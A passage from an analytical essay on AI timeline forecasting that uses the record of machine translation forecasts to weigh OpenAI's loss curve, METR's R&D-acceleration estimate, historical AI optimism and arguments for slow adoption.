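OpenAI's post also links specific losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI also considers an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon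 as 2027.

The break's implications for later years depend on its cause. If AI is speeding up research, the fast rate could continue or increase. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up, and progress should slow once it has done so. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which could have introduced an error.

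The history of translation is a reason not to extrapolate the steep part of the trend very far. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, a line through neural MT's early results would have greatly overshot its final score. OpenAI's new rate likewise comes from a small number of models over less than a year.

Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of general capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after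 pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Even a reliable loss curve would not let forecasters predict what a model can do. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. Translation researchers had the same problem, because a lower loss did not reliably mean better translations.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is also disputed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that he still adds to, nostalgebraist (2024) proposes another explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models,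 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's speed-up could come from the same change of method, made later. If he is right, the AI Futures forecast attributes too much of the speed-up to AI doing research.

Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. As with translation, whether progress sped up depends partly on the test.

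### What carries over from translation

Translation is one of the few abilities that people kept forecasting throughout a very large increase in computing power. The machine in the MT back-cast is nearly 11 orders of magnitude faster than the IBM 701 of 1954. Bio Anchors had to cover a similar increase, 12 orders of magnitude, so the translation record shows how forecasts can fail over an increase of about that size.

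Machine translation also changed methods twice, and general AI has already had at least one change in method that pretraining curves did not predict. Forecasters in both fields have had to decide whether to extrapolate from the current method or allow for an unknown one, with little evidence about when it would arrive.

Disputes about when a milestone was reached also affect forecasts of advanced AI. Estimates of when machines matched an untrained bilingual range from 2016 to 2024, even though people can compare translations side by side. Definitions matter more for general AI. The superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", but in a later survey they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% and of transformative AI at 3.8%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, and transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in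 the world economy in a single year. When a reported date for "AGI" changes, the definition may also have changed.

The main reasons against generalising from MT are that it is narrow, had plenty of examples to learn from and did little to speed up its own development. Narrowness matters because a system can translate well while failing at many other things. MT came close to human level on single sentences while neural systems still failed tests of common sense. A system that has to replace a researcher cannot leave out the difficult tenth of the job as easily as a translation system can.

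By 2025 the best machine translators were general-purpose language models that had learned translation along with much else. This makes the last few years of machine translation more relevant to general AI, but they can't independently confirm a forecast of general AI because they are part of the same success.

The supply of examples is probably a more serious difference. In coding and mathematics, automatic checks can replace human examples, because a program can test answers as often as reinforcement learning requires. No comparable check exists for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to see whether a choice succeeded. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this difference. The MT record is therefore a better guide to abilities that are easy to check than to the whole job of a scientist.

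Of the differences between MT and advanced AI, feedback could bring dates forward the most. AI that writes code and runs experiments can directly help build its successor, which a translation system does not do. The closest equivalent in MT was training on machine-translated text, which stopped helping once networks grew large enough.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five steps remain, that each would take two years at the old pace, and that AI doubles the pace after every step. The steps then take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, for a total of just under four years instead of ten. But if each step also requires twice as much research as the one before, the effects cancel and every step takes two years. Davidson's model includes both effects, using economists' models of how research spending turns into progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding feedback moved the median date from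 2053 to 2043. The MT record contains no evidence about which effect will be stronger.

### Whether early optimism should count against forecasts now

If people have overestimated AI before, perhaps we should expect advanced AI later than current forecasts suggest. Luke Muehlhauser investigated this for Open Philanthropy by tracking down old predictions and reading them in context. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerate that optimism. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

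Some early predictions were as bold as people remember. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Other cases resemble the legend about Dostert. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services.

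A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists also found more disagreement than the field's reputation for early optimism suggests. Asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. If machines had not reached that level by 2022, the largest group was right.

The machine translation record can test whether forecasts improve when every predicted wait is multiplied by the same number. Dostert expected success within five years, but publishable output in a narrow field took 23. RAND's automation panel expected machine translation with correct grammar in 14 years, but for general text it took at least 52. Both waits were about four times as long as predicted. Multiplying the 2016 survey's forecast of eight years by four gives 32, which would have machines matching an untrained bilingual in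 2048. Even by the later date for that milestone, 2024, the original forecast was right and the adjusted one was 24 years too late.

Newer forecasts of AI do not show a consistent bias towards optimism either. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions with known answers and found no overall bias. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in compute and in the number of research papers. The result for compute is weak evidence about AI, because the questions mostly concerned supercomputers for scientific simulations. The forecasts also extended only a few years ahead and barely beat chance.

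Discounting a forecast makes more sense when it shares a weakness with the early ones, such as depending on a method that nobody has yet shown to work. Dostert's forecast had that weakness, but the 2016 survey came after neural systems had begun to beat statistical ones. Current forecasts have it in part, because models already do some AI research but their ability to choose good research directions is still largely unproven.

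### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They compare it with earlier general technologies such as electricity. People have to turn a new method into useful products, learn where those products are reliable and reorganise work around them, which can take decades. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

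The history of translation supports much of this argument, since translator employment responded slowly to better MT and Canada's weather service kept its translators long after METEO was introduced. Good test results can also overstate how useful a system is, as BLEU scores could for MT. METR reports in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard automatic test.

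But Babel Fish was adopted quickly, because it was free and a bad translation usually did its users little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is therefore strongest where mistakes do serious harm or many people have to change how they work, as in medicine and law. It is weaker inside AI companies, which can adopt their own models immediately and have a strong incentive to do so. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on jobs and economic growth, but not necessarily a Superhuman AI Researcher. Naam's figures suggest that even AI companies get much less from their models than benchmarks imply, so AI may speed up AI research less than the fastest forecasts assume.
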